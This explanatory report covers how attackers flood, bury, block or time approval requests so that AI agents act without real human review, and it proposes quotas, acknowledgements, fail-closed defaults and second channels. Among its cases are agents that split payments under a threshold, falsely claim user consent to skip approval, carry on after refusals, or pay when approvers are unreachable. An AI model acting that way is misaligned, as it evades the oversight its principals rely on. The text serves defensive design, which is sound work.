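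*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines. The typical change hadn't become smaller, and approval of code written by people fell in the same projects. Reviews also took 3.5 times as long to arrive, which the study attributes to requests waiting longer in the queue while reviewers spent less time inspecting them. A growing workload may therefore make reviews both later and shallower. Some of the extra approvals could be deserved, though, because reviewers also learn what an agent does well.

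Many users turn off approval prompts altogether, so an attacker doesn't need to flood them with requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and in 80 of them the agent's actions were approved automatically. Some of those users had turned prompts off to avoid answering hundreds in a session. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

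### How the automated check works

Anthropic's check helps against flooding mainly by reducing the number of approval requests that need an answer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version, in which reading files and editing them inside the user's project needed no check. Riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests, went to a language model that received the user's messages and the proposed commands. It didn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent couldn't use them to win approval.

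The model makes a quick first pass that leans towards blocking, then reconsiders more carefully whatever it flagged. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the second pass cut wrongful blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%. But in a small set of 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped its instructions, the two passes together missed 17%, compared with 6.6% for the quick pass alone. Anthropic says the check doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The trial doesn't contradict that, because its testers weren't reviewing carefully.

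### A simulated approver who tires

Turan used a simulation to ask how much a flood gains from fatigue. The simulated approver catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%, where it stays. In symbols, after n reviews the chance of catching a dangerous action is

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − 25)).

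The attacker hides one malicious action behind many routine ones. The attack depends on how many of the routine actions reach the approver, and therefore on how readily the system asks for approval. Turan took two rates from a language model that scored 125 hand-labelled actions for risk. The system sent 88% of the safe actions to a person at a cautious setting and 26% at a more relaxed one.

With 50 fillers, the cautious setting produces 44 reviews before the malicious action arrives. By then the approver is well past 25 reviews, and the attack succeeds 40% of the time. The relaxed setting produces only 13 reviews, and the attack never succeeds. Asking for approval less often forces the attacker to send more fillers but doesn't prevent the attack. Under the relaxed setting, the attack succeeds 10% of the time with about 110 fillers and 80% of the time with about 250, which is also the maximum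 under the cautious setting.

The numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions. The curve was not fitted to real people, and Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even when fresh. The simulated approver also never rests and never lets a request time out. The attack figures count only malicious actions that a tired approver approves, but a relaxed setting would also let some dangerous actions run without asking anyone. Turan's result is useful as a warning that every needless question uses up attention an attacker would otherwise have to exhaust, but a company can't use it to determine how many questions a day are safe.

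### What agent software does about floods

In their October audit, Kodathala and colleagues tested whether agent frameworks limit the number of pending approval requests. None of the seven they could measure, including the OpenAI Agents SDK, LangGraph and Google's ADK, had a cap or a rate limit. In the five with a built-in way to pause for approval, a single model turn raised 20 requests. In a separate test, they opened 50 requests in Microsoft's governance toolkit, which leaves limits to the surrounding application. Developers can add their own limits to any of these products.

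Kodathala and colleagues also simulated floods against their own approval gateway, which does have limits. The attacker could make up to 30 different malicious requests in one session. The simulated approver checked the main fields of each request and missed certain kinds of difference at assumed rates, such as 20% for a small change in an email address. The flood always got an approval when the limits were removed, and got one 45% to 60% of the time when they were in place, depending on the settings, though each setting had only 20 trials.

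The flood worked even though this approver never got tired, because each request was another chance at a mistake. At a miss rate of 20%, at least one of 30 independent attempts succeeds 99.9% of the time. If the gateway locks the requester out after three attempts, at least one succeeds 49% of the time, which is close to the simulated result. Lowering the miss rate to 5% as well would reduce that to 14%. A company therefore needs both a limit on the number of attempts and better review to lower the chance that each one works.

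### Login prompts as a precedent

Attackers were flooding people with approval requests before AI agents existed. Many companies protect logins with a phone app that prompts the employee to tap to approve. Someone who has stolen the employee's password can trigger these prompts repeatedly, which security staff call *prompt bombing* or *push bombing*.

In September 2022, according to Uber's *Security update* (2022), an attacker who had probably bought an Uber contractor's password repeatedly tried to log in to the contractor's account. The contractor received an approval request each time and eventually accepted one. The attacker then reached other employees' accounts, internal messages and a tool the finance team used to manage some invoices.

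"Bombing" attacks usually involve fewer requests than the name suggests. Cisco Talos' *How are attackers trying to bypass MFA* draws on 15,000 such attacks between June 2023 and May 2024, of which users accepted 5%. Most users who accepted had received one to five requests, and very few had received 20 to 50. In the US, the attempts peaked between 8 and 9 a.m. Eastern time, when people expect to log in.

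Weinert (2022) reported in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* that about 1% of Microsoft's users accept a simple approval request on the first try. If a user had a 1% chance of accepting each of five independent prompts, they would accept at least one 4.9% of the time, which is close to Cisco's figure. The two companies studied different users, so this could be coincidence. But it fits the idea that attackers benefit mostly from a few extra chances at a busy moment, and a limit set to catch hundreds of requests would miss an attack that sends only a few.

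A login attempt fails if nobody answers the prompt, so the attacker needs the user to approve it. Cisco Talos notes that the prompts expired after 60 seconds and that "No response" was the most common reason for failure. But if an agent goes ahead when nobody answers its approval request, the attacker doesn't need anyone's approval.

#### Number matching

The standard remedy for prompt bombing is *number matching*, in which the login screen displays a number that the employee has to type into the phone app. An employee who didn't start the login doesn't have the number, so they can't approve it by accident or out of annoyance. CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022) says this also discourages attackers from sending floods, because more prompts no longer improve their chances. CISA treats it as an interim measure for organisations that can't yet use stronger methods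 that also resist fake login pages. Microsoft has since made number matching compulsory for prompts in its own app, as ITPro's *Microsoft Authenticator mandates number matching to counter MFA fatigue attacks* reported.

The current US guidance, NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, no longer accepts prompts where the user compares two codes and taps to approve, because people may tap without comparing. The user has to transfer the code from one device to the other. Picking it from a short list isn't enough, since a user could guess. NIST also recommends limiting the rate or total number of prompts since the last successful login.

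Neither agency says how many attacks number matching prevents. The reasoning behind it is strong, but attackers still use prompt bombing, which Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found in 14% of social engineering incidents, according to DomainTools.

Number matching doesn't carry over to agents unchanged. It protects logins because an employee who is logging in sees the number and an attacker's victim doesn't. A finance manager never starts the agent's requests, so the manager has no second screen showing a number. If the request itself displayed one, the manager could copy it as mindlessly as tapping a button.

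A closer equivalent is to ask for something the approver can learn only by doing the check. For the $18,000 invoice, the finance manager could call the supplier on the phone number already in the company's records, ask for the last four digits of the new account and type them in. The system would compare them with the account on the invoice. A tired manager couldn't approve the invoice just by clicking, and a false invoice would fail unless the fraudster also controlled the supplier's phone.

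The drawback of slower approval is a longer queue. If each review took ten minutes instead of four, the two approvers would finish 24 requests before the timeout instead of 60. Slower approval is still worthwhile when the agent refuses unanswered requests and the main threat is fraud, but not when the request is to disconnect a hacked server, because the attacker benefits from delay.

### Asking less often without asking too little

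The easiest defence against a flood is to filter out junk before it becomes approval requests. Before the invoice agent asks anyone for approval, ordinary code can check whether the company ordered the goods and whether it has already paid an invoice with the same number. If 250 of the 300 invoices fail these checks, the agent can reject them, and the approvers can review the other 50 in an hour and 40 minutes.

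Letting actions go ahead without asking is riskier. Kodathala and colleagues compared policies using a simulated approver who became more likely to approve with every prompt. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the agent asked about everything and in 62% when it asked about nothing. When it asked only about amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, but 25 of those 31 percentage points came from actions that the agent had stopped asking about. The ranking of the policies also depended on how quickly the approver was assumed to tire.

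Attackers can also keep payments below the approval threshold. In another of the simulations, the agent split a $500 payment into ten payments of $50, each too small to need approval. This always worked when the gateway checked only individual payments, and never worked when it also checked their total over ten minutes. The approval threshold, like the cap on unreviewed payments, therefore has to apply to a running total.

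Fewer prompts don't necessarily make people stricter. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group answered a prompt for every action. Another first wrote a standing rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

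The rules reduced the prompts from 18 to about 11 per person. But people with rules let through about 60% of the excessive actions, compared with about 40% for those who answered every prompt. The people with rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they usually approved the action when asked. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through, 133 had a person's approval. Eighteen prompts is a light load, so the study provides little evidence about exhausted approvers. It does provide evidence against the idea that people who get fewer prompts will use the spare attention to refuse more. If a company never wants an action taken, a rule that always blocks it is safer than one that asks for approval.

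Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend rotating people through oversight duty to protect their attention. This suits an ordinary workload, but a flood can exhaust everyone on any rota. If approvers started to tire after 25 reviews, as Turan assumed, 300 requests would require 12 fresh people.

### Limits on what one requester can send

Kodathala and colleagues' gateway combines five limits. It merges identical retries, allows one pending request per session, accepts at most six calls a minute per session, caps pending requests at three per approver, and locks out a requester after three refusals. These are sensible starting points for an invoice agent, though most need some adjustment.

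Merging duplicate requests stops an agent from filling the queue by asking the same question repeatedly. An attacker can easily evade a strict test for duplicates by changing the amount by a cent, so grouping payment requests by supplier and bank account catches more. The approver should still see each amount, and each approval should release only one payment.

Merging requests also complicates their deadlines. Suppose approval requests time out after two hours, and an attacker sends a copy of a supplier's invoice at 9:00, before the genuine one arrives at 10:55. If the system merges the two requests and keeps the earlier deadline, the request for the genuine invoice expires after five minutes. If each new copy restarts the clock instead, the attacker can keep a request open indefinitely. Giving each request its own deadline, even when the approver sees them as a group, avoids both problems.

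If each session can have only one pending request, the agent can't raise its next request until the current one is answered or expires, so most of a flood waits in the mailbox instead of the approver's queue. Invoices in the mailbox can't time out if the timer starts only when the approver gets the request, but a genuine invoice behind 300 false ones can still wait a long time. An attacker may be able to open more sessions, so the gateway also has a cap per approver.

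The rate limit is the weakest of the five for this purpose. It allows six calls a minute, or 360 an hour, which is 12 times what the two approvers in the illustration can review. That limit protects the software from overload, but to protect the approvers, the company has to base the limit on how fast they can read.

A cap per requester also depends on who counts as the requester. All 300 requests come from the same invoice agent, so a cap on the agent makes honest suppliers share a limit with the attacker. The system should instead count each request against the sender of the invoice that caused it. Email addresses are free, so an attacker can use a new one for every message, and all unknown senders should therefore share one small allowance. Established suppliers can each have their own allowance, provided that the system verifies who sent the message.

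#### Lockout after refusals

A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several of an agent's requests, then watched it carry on with a different approach and was unsure whether it still respected the limit. A lockout stops this if it blocks any attempt at the same goal, not just the exact command.

Anthropic's Claude Code has a version of this rule. If the automated check blocks an agent three times in a row, or 20 times in a session, a person has to take over the approvals. If nobody is available, Claude Code ends the process. Failing closed in this way suits a coding task that someone can restart later.

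An attacker who wants work to stop can exploit the same rule. By submitting three invoices that the finance manager is certain to refuse, the attacker would lock out the invoice agent, and no supplier would get paid. As with account lockouts, the system should block the source of the bad requests and leave the agent running for everyone else. It should also count only refusals by a person, because otherwise an attacker who caused three timeouts could lock out an honest supplier.

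CISA advises companies to investigate login prompts that employees deny, because a denied prompt may mean someone else has the password. Three refused invoices from one supplier's address warrant investigation too, since a criminal may be using the supplier's mailbox.

### Dividing the queue so that an attacker cannot fill it

A cap that everyone shares can make the attack easier. The gateway allows three pending requests per approver. If the finance manager is in a one-hour meeting, an attacker can fill that limit with three junk invoices from different addresses, and the system will reject the next genuine request. Without the cap, the manager could clear the junk in 12 minutes after the meeting and reach the genuine request well before its two-hour timeout. The cap reduces the number of emails the attacker needs to crowd out genuine requests from 300 to three.

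The total number of pending requests still has to match what the approvers can handle. Two people who each review 15 requests an hour can finish 60 within a two-hour timeout. If the system never allows more than 60 pending requests, an admitted request won't expire merely because the queue was too long. The company should set the limit lower, because people take breaks.

In this illustration, the company divides those places into separate quotas: 40 for established suppliers (at most four each), 10 for all unknown senders combined, and 10 for urgent requests. An attacker sends 300 invoices from unknown addresses. Ten genuine invoices from established suppliers and two urgent requests to disconnect computers arrive just after them. The approvers take requests in order of arrival, but with separate quotas they take urgent ones first.

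| Rule | Junk requests reviewed | Genuine invoices reviewed | Urgent requests reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 60 of 300 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 2 |
| One shared cap of 60 | 60 of 300 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 2 |
| Separate quotas | 10 of 300 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 2 |

With separate quotas, the approvers have 22 requests to read, which takes about 45 minutes. The shared cap does no better than having no limit, except that it turns away genuine senders immediately instead of leaving them to wait two hours for a timeout.

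Approvers work on ordinary requests until an urgent one arrives and then deal with that first, so the reserved places don't leave anyone idle. The limit of 10 stops an attacker who can raise false alarms from occupying the approvers with them all day. Alarms also need a limit per computer, or one computer that raises many alarms could take all 10 places.

Neither the agent nor the sender should be able to declare a request urgent. In one of the simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, the agent avoided approval altogether by falsely claiming that a user had asked for a change. If the word "urgent" were enough to get an invoice into the places reserved for urgent requests, attackers would put it in every junk invoice. Urgency should instead depend on the type of action, so that a request to disconnect a hacked computer qualifies and a payment doesn't, whatever the request says.

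#### What to do with requests that don't fit

In the illustration, there is no room for 290 junk requests. The system has to refuse them, because letting them through would give an attacker a faster way past the approvers than waiting for the timeout.

Putting requests on hold when the queue is full is safer but prolongs the attack. As soon as an approver clears a place, a held request takes it, so one burst of 300 requests keeps the quota for unknown senders full for hours. A hold followed by a refusal is still a good default for a payment request that got a place but went unanswered. Requests that never got a place should end immediately, with a message that the queue was full. The agent can then tell the sender to try again later.

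When a request is urgent, even a quick refusal may give an intruder what they want. The agent can still take its stopgap action, which doesn't have to go through the approval queue.

Quotas can't separate an honest new supplier from the attacker. A new supplier whose first invoice arrives during the flood competes with 300 others for 10 places and probably won't get one. The company can prevent most of these cases by having employees register a new supplier when they place the first order, so that the invoice doesn't come from an unknown sender. A criminal who takes over an established supplier's mailbox gets that supplier's four places and can block its genuine invoices, but the other suppliers keep their places.

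## Making sure the request reached the approver

A reserved place in the queue doesn't help if the finance manager never receives the request. Suppose the invoice agent asks for approval and, after the four-hour timeout, the log shows "no response". The manager may have read the request and hesitated, or the mail server may have lost the notice. The company needs to know which happened, because hiring more approvers won't fix a delivery failure.

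A missing answer can mean four different things, and each leaves different evidence.

| State | Evidence in the records | Possible causes | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not sent | A paused payment with no outgoing notice | A crashed notifier, a cut connection | Alert whoever runs the system |
| Sent but not delivered | An outgoing notice, but no receipt from the manager's phone | A mail fault, a full mailbox, an intruder who intercepts the notice | Use a second channel |
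| Delivered but not opened | A receipt from the phone, but no record of anyone opening the request | The manager is away, has notifications off, or can't find the notice among junk | Call the manager, then try a colleague |
| Opened but not answered | The time of opening, but no decision | Doubt, an interruption, a bribe, a lost reply | Ask the manager |

The last three rows depend on *acknowledgements*, which are signals from the approver's side that a request has arrived or been opened. An acknowledgement doesn't count as an answer to the request. When a mail server accepts an email, that proves only that the server has it, not that it has reached the manager, whose phone may be switched off. Evidence that the manager opened the request should come from the approval app while the manager is logged in, because some mail security programs automatically open links to scan them.

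If the manager taps "reject" and the reply never arrives, the company's records look the same as if the manager had opened the request and not answered. The app should therefore show a decision as final only after the approval system confirms receiving it. Otherwise, the manager will think the matter is settled even when the reply was lost.

These records show where a request stopped but often not why, so the agent still can't tell an attack from a fault. Where the request stopped should determine whom the system alerts and which route it tries next, but never whether the payment goes out. The audited invoice agent broke this rule when it paid because its email service had crashed.

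### The login system that let everyone in

FBI and CISA's *Russian State-Sponsored Cyber Actors Gain Network Access by Exploiting Default Multifactor Authentication* (2022) describes a 2021 case in which attackers exploited the same kind of mistake at a non-governmental organisation. The organisation used Duo, a Cisco product that asks for a second proof of identity after the password, such as a tap on a phone.

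The attackers guessed an account's weak password. Duo no longer covered the account because nobody had used it for a long time, but the organisation hadn't disabled it. Duo's default settings let the attackers register their own device. Once inside the network, they used a Windows flaw to gain administrator rights.

With those rights, they cut the login system off from the Duo service that performed the second check. By default, the login system let users in if it couldn't reach the service, so a password alone was enough. The attackers collected more passwords, got into other accounts the same way, and reached the organisation's cloud storage and email.

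The request for a second check never reached Duo, and the login system allowed the login anyway. The attack didn't require Duo's service to fail or an employee to approve anything.

The FBI and CISA warn that any login system of this type can fail open, not only Duo's. They advise organisations to review their settings for cases that fail open or let dormant accounts register new devices, and then to require the second check from every user. They also recommend disabling inactive accounts in every system and monitoring for unauthorised changes.

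A default of refusing would have stopped this method, but it might not have stopped the attackers for long, because they had administrator rights and an administrator can change the default after installation. Both the default and the machine that applies it need protection.

#### What the vendor does now

Duo has since changed the default for Windows logins. Up to version 4.2.2, the software let users in by default when the service was unreachable. Version 4.3.0, released in 2024, refuses them unless the customer chooses otherwise. But one of the two types of installer keeps the old setting during an upgrade, so a computer with up-to-date software may still fail open.

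The change doesn't cover all of the company's products. Duo's *Guide to Business Continuity Preparedness* (2026) still describes "fail safe" as the default for its Authentication Proxy, a program that handles the second check for other systems. Duo uses "fail safe" to mean fail open, nearly the opposite of the "fail-safe defaults" that computer scientists recommend. An auditor who saw "safe" in a settings file could easily approve a setting that lets people in unchecked.

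The guide says refusing access is the most secure option in all scenarios, and suggests letting users in only where no law, contract or sensitive data requires the second check. It also says the service has been available more than 99.99% of the time for over four years, which means less than 53 minutes of outage a year. Refusing access during those minutes would do most customers little harm. But that figure excludes faults in a customer's own network, and the attackers in 2021 cut the connection at the customer's end.

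Duo's software applies its default, which can let a user in without a request being sent, only when the service is unreachable or has a critical problem. If the service works but Apple's notification system doesn't deliver the prompt to an iPhone, the default doesn't apply and the user can't log in. A customer who tested only the second case would wrongly conclude that the product fails closed, so a company should test each of the four states separately.

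Unlike the audited invoice agent, the Authentication Proxy clearly records when it applies its default, noting that it allowed or denied the login because of a failure. This happens on the customer's own equipment, so Duo advises customers to monitor for those entries themselves. Apereo's *Multifactor Authentication* describes a much worse option in CAS, an open-source login system. One of its failure modes skips the second check, lets the user in and reports the check as done. An approval system that did the same would record "approved" for a payment nobody had seen, and no later review of the records could detect the error.

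### Alerts buried under junk

An attacker can keep an approver from finding a notice without blocking it. *Defense and Mitigations from E-mail Bombing* (2024), an alert from HC3, a US government office that warns hospitals about cyberattacks, describes attackers who flood an inbox so that the victim misses sign-in warnings or details of a financial transaction.

Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre reported a rise in such cases in February (*Week 6*, 2026). Often the criminals have already got into the victim's bank or shopping account and made a transaction, and the flood hides the one email that would reveal it. Most of the junk is genuine confirmation messages from legitimate companies, so ordinary spam filters usually let it through.

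Payer and Wüest (2026), in *Subscription Bombing*, analysed 24 waves of these attacks on European companies between October and December 2024, totalling 46,970 emails. The average wave brought 1,516 emails an hour to mailboxes that normally received fewer than ten. More than 70% of the emails had a spam score low enough to reach the inbox without extra filtering. The victims were mostly managers at director level or above, the kind of people a company might choose as approvers. No attack took place between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m.

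A manager who spent one second on each subject line would need 25 minutes to look through an hour's flood, and could still miss the approval request. The attack is also cheap. Payer and Wüest found services that charge between $5 and $50 to send 5,000 emails, a tiny fraction of what a fraudster can gain if the agent pays when nobody answers.

The 24 waves came from customers of one email security company, so they give a good idea of what a flood looks like but not of how often companies face one. They also don't show how many alerts the victims missed.

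A flood can also keep an approval request from being delivered at all. Payer and Wüest explain that some mail systems reject even legitimate messages once a mailbox or server passes its limit. Waiting for the flood to end may not work. *Diving into Email Bomb Attack*, a two-year study, found that the emails often kept coming for months after an attacker had paid for a single day.

Criminals have used phone calls in the same way. IC3's *Fraudulent Telephone Calls Allowing Fraudsters Access to Consumer Financial and Brokerage Accounts* (2010), a notice from the FBI's centre for internet crime, describes thieves who changed the details of victims' accounts and then swamped their phones with thousands of calls. According to a warning from the time, quoted by the SANS Internet Storm Center, the calls tied up the numbers the banks had on record, so the banks couldn't reach customers to check the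 changes. The thieves had enough time to move the money, which suggests that at least some transfers went ahead without the check.

CISA's *Telephony Denial of Service Attacks* describes an emergency call centre that dealt with phone floods daily throughout 2020 and 2021. The floods affected only its non-emergency lines, but centres often give those numbers to alarm companies. A company that relies on calling its approver, or on calling a supplier to confirm a bank account, should expect that an attacker could keep the line busy. If the call doesn't get through, the payment must stay on hold.

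NCSC advises victims to check their important accounts directly as well as searching the inbox for hidden warnings. An approver similarly needs a list of pending requests that they can open at any time, even if no notice arrived. Duo offers this for logins, so users who have turned off notifications can still open the app and find the request.

Payer and Wüest recommend limiting how many emails an inbox accepts from unknown senders and marking known senders during an attack. These measures help, but approval notices are safer in an app or mailbox that accepts messages only from the approval system. Junk sent to the finance manager's public email address then won't hide a request.

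### A notice path the agent cannot write to

The first defence is to keep the agent from controlling the approval notices. A separate program should receive the proposed payment, save it, and send the notice. The agent shouldn't be able to change the recipient, edit the text, delete a notice or mute the channel. Otherwise, an invoice agent with access to many of the company's mailboxes could follow an injected instruction to delete the notice about a payment it proposed.

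Keeping the agent out of the notices doesn't help if it can pay without raising a request. The rule check therefore has to run where payments leave the company, and the payment system should release money only with an approval it can verify independently. The organisation that the Russian attackers entered let them in when it lost contact with the checker. If the payment system needs a code from the finance manager's device for each payment to a changed account, an attacker who cuts the connection only stops the payment.

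That still suits someone who wants a genuine payment to fail, so the company also needs to notice quickly when the connection is down.

### Regular test signals

A company can send harmless test messages through the approval channel at fixed times and check that they arrive. If it sends one every hour, a fault that starts at a random moment goes unnoticed for about 30 minutes on average and an hour at most. If it sends one every week, the average is three and a half days, and almost every request made in that time would expire if requests time out after four hours.

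A test of an approval channel should end with a receipt from the approver's device. Duo recommends that developers who write their own connection to its service run two automatic checks, one that the service responds and one that their credentials work. Both checks end at Duo's servers, so they would succeed even if no prompts were reaching anyone's phone.

Both ends should check for missing signals. The approval system can raise an alarm when no receipt comes back, but an attacker who controls that system could suppress it. The manager's app should therefore also warn the manager if it hasn't received the expected signal for, say, 90 minutes.

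The device can answer the hourly tests by itself. Asking the manager to tap a button 24 times a day would waste attention they need for real requests, but asking for one tap at the start of each working day would also detect a phone left in a drawer.

Numbering the messages consecutively exposes an intruder at the messaging service who holds back one notice and lets everything else through, which tests alone don't catch. Suppose the tests and the real notices share one numbered series, and the intruder blocks notice 43. When the next hourly test arrives as number 44, the app can detect that 43 is missing and report it. To hide the gap, the intruder would have to block every later message too, which would set off the alarm for missing tests. This works only if the intruder can't change the numbers, so the approval system has to sign each message with a key that the messaging service doesn't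 have.

If a test fails, the system should treat the channel as faulty for every pending request. It can alert the people who maintain the channel, move urgent requests to another channel and hold the rest.

### A timer that starts on acknowledgement

In the usual design, the timer starts when the agent makes the request. If the agent asks at 9:00 with a four-hour timeout and the mail server is down until 12:30, the manager has half an hour to respond before the timeout expires at 13:00. If the timer starts when the notice arrives, the manager has until 16:30.

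Setting separate deadlines for delivery and for the answer also exposes a blocked notice much sooner. A manager may need hours to look into a changed bank account, but a working phone returns a receipt within seconds. If no receipt has arrived after ten minutes, the system can try another channel instead of waiting the full four hours.

This is most useful when delay helps the attacker. If the system waits two minutes for a receipt before calling someone else, the intruder in the earlier example, who copies files worth $1,000 an hour, gains about $33 from the delay. The system still starts the one-hour traffic block when it sends the request, without waiting for a receipt.

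The company has to choose which acknowledgement starts the timer. If arrival starts it, the time can run out while the notice sits unread among junk messages. If opening starts it, the approver gets the full four hours, but a bribed or careless manager can delay the decision indefinitely by never opening the request. An attacker who blocks the notice or the returning receipt can do the same.

The timer therefore needs a second, fixed deadline that starts when the agent makes the request and ends in a refusal whatever has or hasn't arrived. The hold recommended earlier for payments, followed by a refusal after three working days, already provides one. Here are the settings for the invoice agent, as an illustration:

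| Time limit | Starts when | If it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes for a receipt | The system sends the notice | Try the second channel |
| 1 hour to open the request | The receipt arrives | Call the manager, then a colleague in the finance team |
| 4 hours to answer | The manager opens the request | Hold the payment and remind the manager |
| 3 working days in total | The agent makes the request | Refuse the payment and record the last state it reached |

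None of the time limits in the table leads to a payment when it expires. A saboteur who blocks every message for three working days still gets the invoice refused, but the company finds out after ten minutes that something is wrong and has the rest of the three days to reach somebody.

An attacker who can forge receipts could make the system treat an undelivered request as delivered, which would prevent it from trying the second channel. Each receipt should therefore carry a code that only the manager's device can produce and that is valid only for that request.

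A genuine acknowledgement shows that the request arrived, but the approver may not have paid attention to it. The testers in Anthropic's trial approved most of the dangerous commands, even though each one was displayed on their screens. A record that the manager opened a request for two seconds before approving it is better evidence that the request arrived than that the manager reviewed it.

### A second channel with different weak points

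Adding approvers helps less than it seems if one fault can cut all of them off. If three approvers are each unreachable 10% of the time, all three are unreachable at once 0.1% of the time (10% × 10% × 10%), but that calculation assumes their absences are independent.

Now suppose each approver is still unreachable 10% of the time, but half of that is because a shared notification service is down 5% of the time. All three are then unreachable whenever the service is down, plus the rare times when it works but they are all away. That comes to about 5% of the time, 50 times as often as if each approver were unreachable independently.

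| Arrangement | Nobody reachable | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Three approvers with independent absences | 0.1% | About 9 |
| Three approvers, one shared service | 5% | About 440 |
| Six approvers, one shared service | 5% | About 440 |
| Three approvers, two independent services | 0.3% | About 23 |

Doubling the number of approvers makes almost no difference, because the shared service accounts for nearly all of the 5%. Adding a second service that is also down 5% of the time, but at unrelated times, removes most of that 5%, because both services are down at once only 0.25% of the time.

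These figures cover only accidental failures. An attacker who can disable the shared service will choose when to do it, so its usual 5% failure rate is a poor guide to the risk of an attack. Two services that rarely fail on the same day may also share a weakness that only an attacker would use, such as an administrator account that controls both.

To find shared weak points, the company can list everything each channel depends on. The finance manager's email and chat app may both require the same company login, in which case an attacker who locks that account blocks both. A text message avoids the login but still needs the manager's phone. A call to a colleague's desk needs neither the login nor the manager's phone, but it works only if the office phones don't run over the network that has failed.

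Duo similarly advises customers who use Microsoft's login service to keep an emergency administrator account that uses Microsoft's second check instead of Duo's. They can then still log in and change settings when Duo is unavailable.

The system should switch channels before the first one fails completely. To detect a flood, MITRE ATT&CK's *Email Bombing* (2025) advises defenders to look for a sudden jump in the volume of mail to one mailbox. If that mailbox belongs to an approver, the system should immediately send new requests through the second channel, even if the mail server is still accepting messages.

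Attackers use second channels too. In November, Fortra's *Mail Bombing as a Pretext* described criminals who flood a person's email and, as the volume peaks, contact them on Microsoft Teams posing as IT support. An approver with 1,500 new emails may accept the help. The company should tell approvers in advance which second channel it will use. Messages on that channel should only ask approvers to open the approval app themselves. If a message contains a link, asks for a password or offers to take control of the computer, the approver should treat it as part of the attack.

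## Covering nights, weekends and holidays

A second channel doesn't help if everyone it reaches is off duty. Suppose a company's approvers work from nine to five, Monday to Friday, and approval requests time out after two hours. *Staffed time*, when a named approver is on duty and reachable, is then 40 of the week's 168 hours.

With approvers working from 9:00 to 17:00 on weekdays and a two-hour timeout, any request sent between 17:00 on Monday and 7:00 on Tuesday expires while nobody is on duty. That gap is 14 hours long and occurs on four weeknights, for a total of 56 hours. The weekend adds 62 more, from 17:00 on Friday to 7:00 on Monday. A request sent at a random time therefore has a 70% chance (118 of 168 hours) of expiring without an approver on duty at any point. Approvers have the full two hours to respond only to requests sent between 9:00 and 15:00 on working days, which is 30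 hours a week.

For any timeout of T hours, an unstaffed gap of G hours contributes max(0, G − T) such hours. With four gaps of 16 hours and one of 64, a longer timeout helps less than one might expect:

| Timeout | Hours of the week when a request would expire unseen | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 118 | 70% |
| 4 hours | 108 | 64% |
| 8 hours | 88 | 52% |
| 24 hours | 40 | 24% |

These shares describe an agent that sends requests at random times around the clock. An attacker who times a request for 17:00 on Friday succeeds every time, with any timeout in the table. Only a timeout longer than the longest gap in coverage prevents this, and that gap is 64 hours on an ordinary weekend and 88 hours if Monday is a holiday.

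### Evidence that attackers choose their hours

The closest figures for the timed requests that Nguyen and colleagues describe are about ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Ransomware attackers also benefit when nobody is there to respond.

The security company Sophos investigated 661 attacks on its customers between November 2024 and October 2025. It reported in *Nowhere, man* (2026) that attackers launched 88% of the ransomware outside the victim's business hours. The figure was 83% the year before, according to SecurityBrief UK.

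Sophos counts 8:00 to 18:00 on weekdays as business hours, so 70% of attacks would fall outside them if they were spread evenly through the week. The actual share was 88%, which means that about three times as many attacks were launched per hour outside business hours as during them. In a wider set of 321 attacks since 2023, 37% began between 23:00 and 3:00, a period that makes up 17% of the day.

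Sophos has a commercial interest in these numbers because it sells the round-the-clock monitoring that Sophos (2026) recommends. Its cases may also overstate how often attacks happen outside office hours, because staff who stop an attack during the working day may never need to call in investigators. Some attackers may be working office hours in another time zone, though the victim's approvers are asleep either way.

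Semperis, which sells protection for login systems, worked with the research firm Censuswide to survey companies for its *Ransomware Holiday Risk Report* (2025). IAPP's *Thought for the week* puts the sample at 1,500 IT and security professionals. Of those who reported a ransomware attack, 52% said it came on a weekend or holiday. Such days make up about 31% of the year in a country with ten public holidays.

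But Sophos found launches spread almost evenly over the seven days, which would put only about 29% at weekends. Sophos's figure is probably the better guide, because investigators worked out the times from evidence while Semperis relied on what people reported. The four weeknights add up to 64 unstaffed hours, the same as the weekend, so a company that arranges cover only for the weekend leaves half of its unstaffed hours uncovered.

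In the Semperis survey, 78% of organisations with a security operations centre (the team that watches for intrusions) said they cut its staff by at least half on weekends and holidays, and 6% said they left it unstaffed.

The US government advisory *Ransomware Awareness for Holidays and Weekends* (FBI and CISA, 2021) described attacks on an energy company before Mother's Day weekend, a meat producer over Memorial Day and a software supplier over the Fourth of July. The last attack affected hundreds of organisations. Three examples can't establish a rate, but it is plausible that, as the agencies say, attackers get a head start because defenders are short of staff for several days.

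### The Bangladesh Bank theft, February 2016

The thieves who robbed Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 used the weekends of two countries and a public holiday in a third. *Opinion & Order* (Schofield, 2020), a US court ruling, gives an hour-by-hour timeline. Schofield took the facts from the central bank's lawsuit against RCBC, a bank in Manila, and accepted them only to decide whether the case could proceed, so no trial had tested them.

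North Korean hackers had been inside the network of Bangladesh's central bank for months. Starting at 20:55 on Thursday 4 February, when the staff in Dhaka had left and it was still morning in New York, they sent 70 payment orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where the central bank kept about $1 billion. The orders went through SWIFT, the system banks use to send each other payment instructions.

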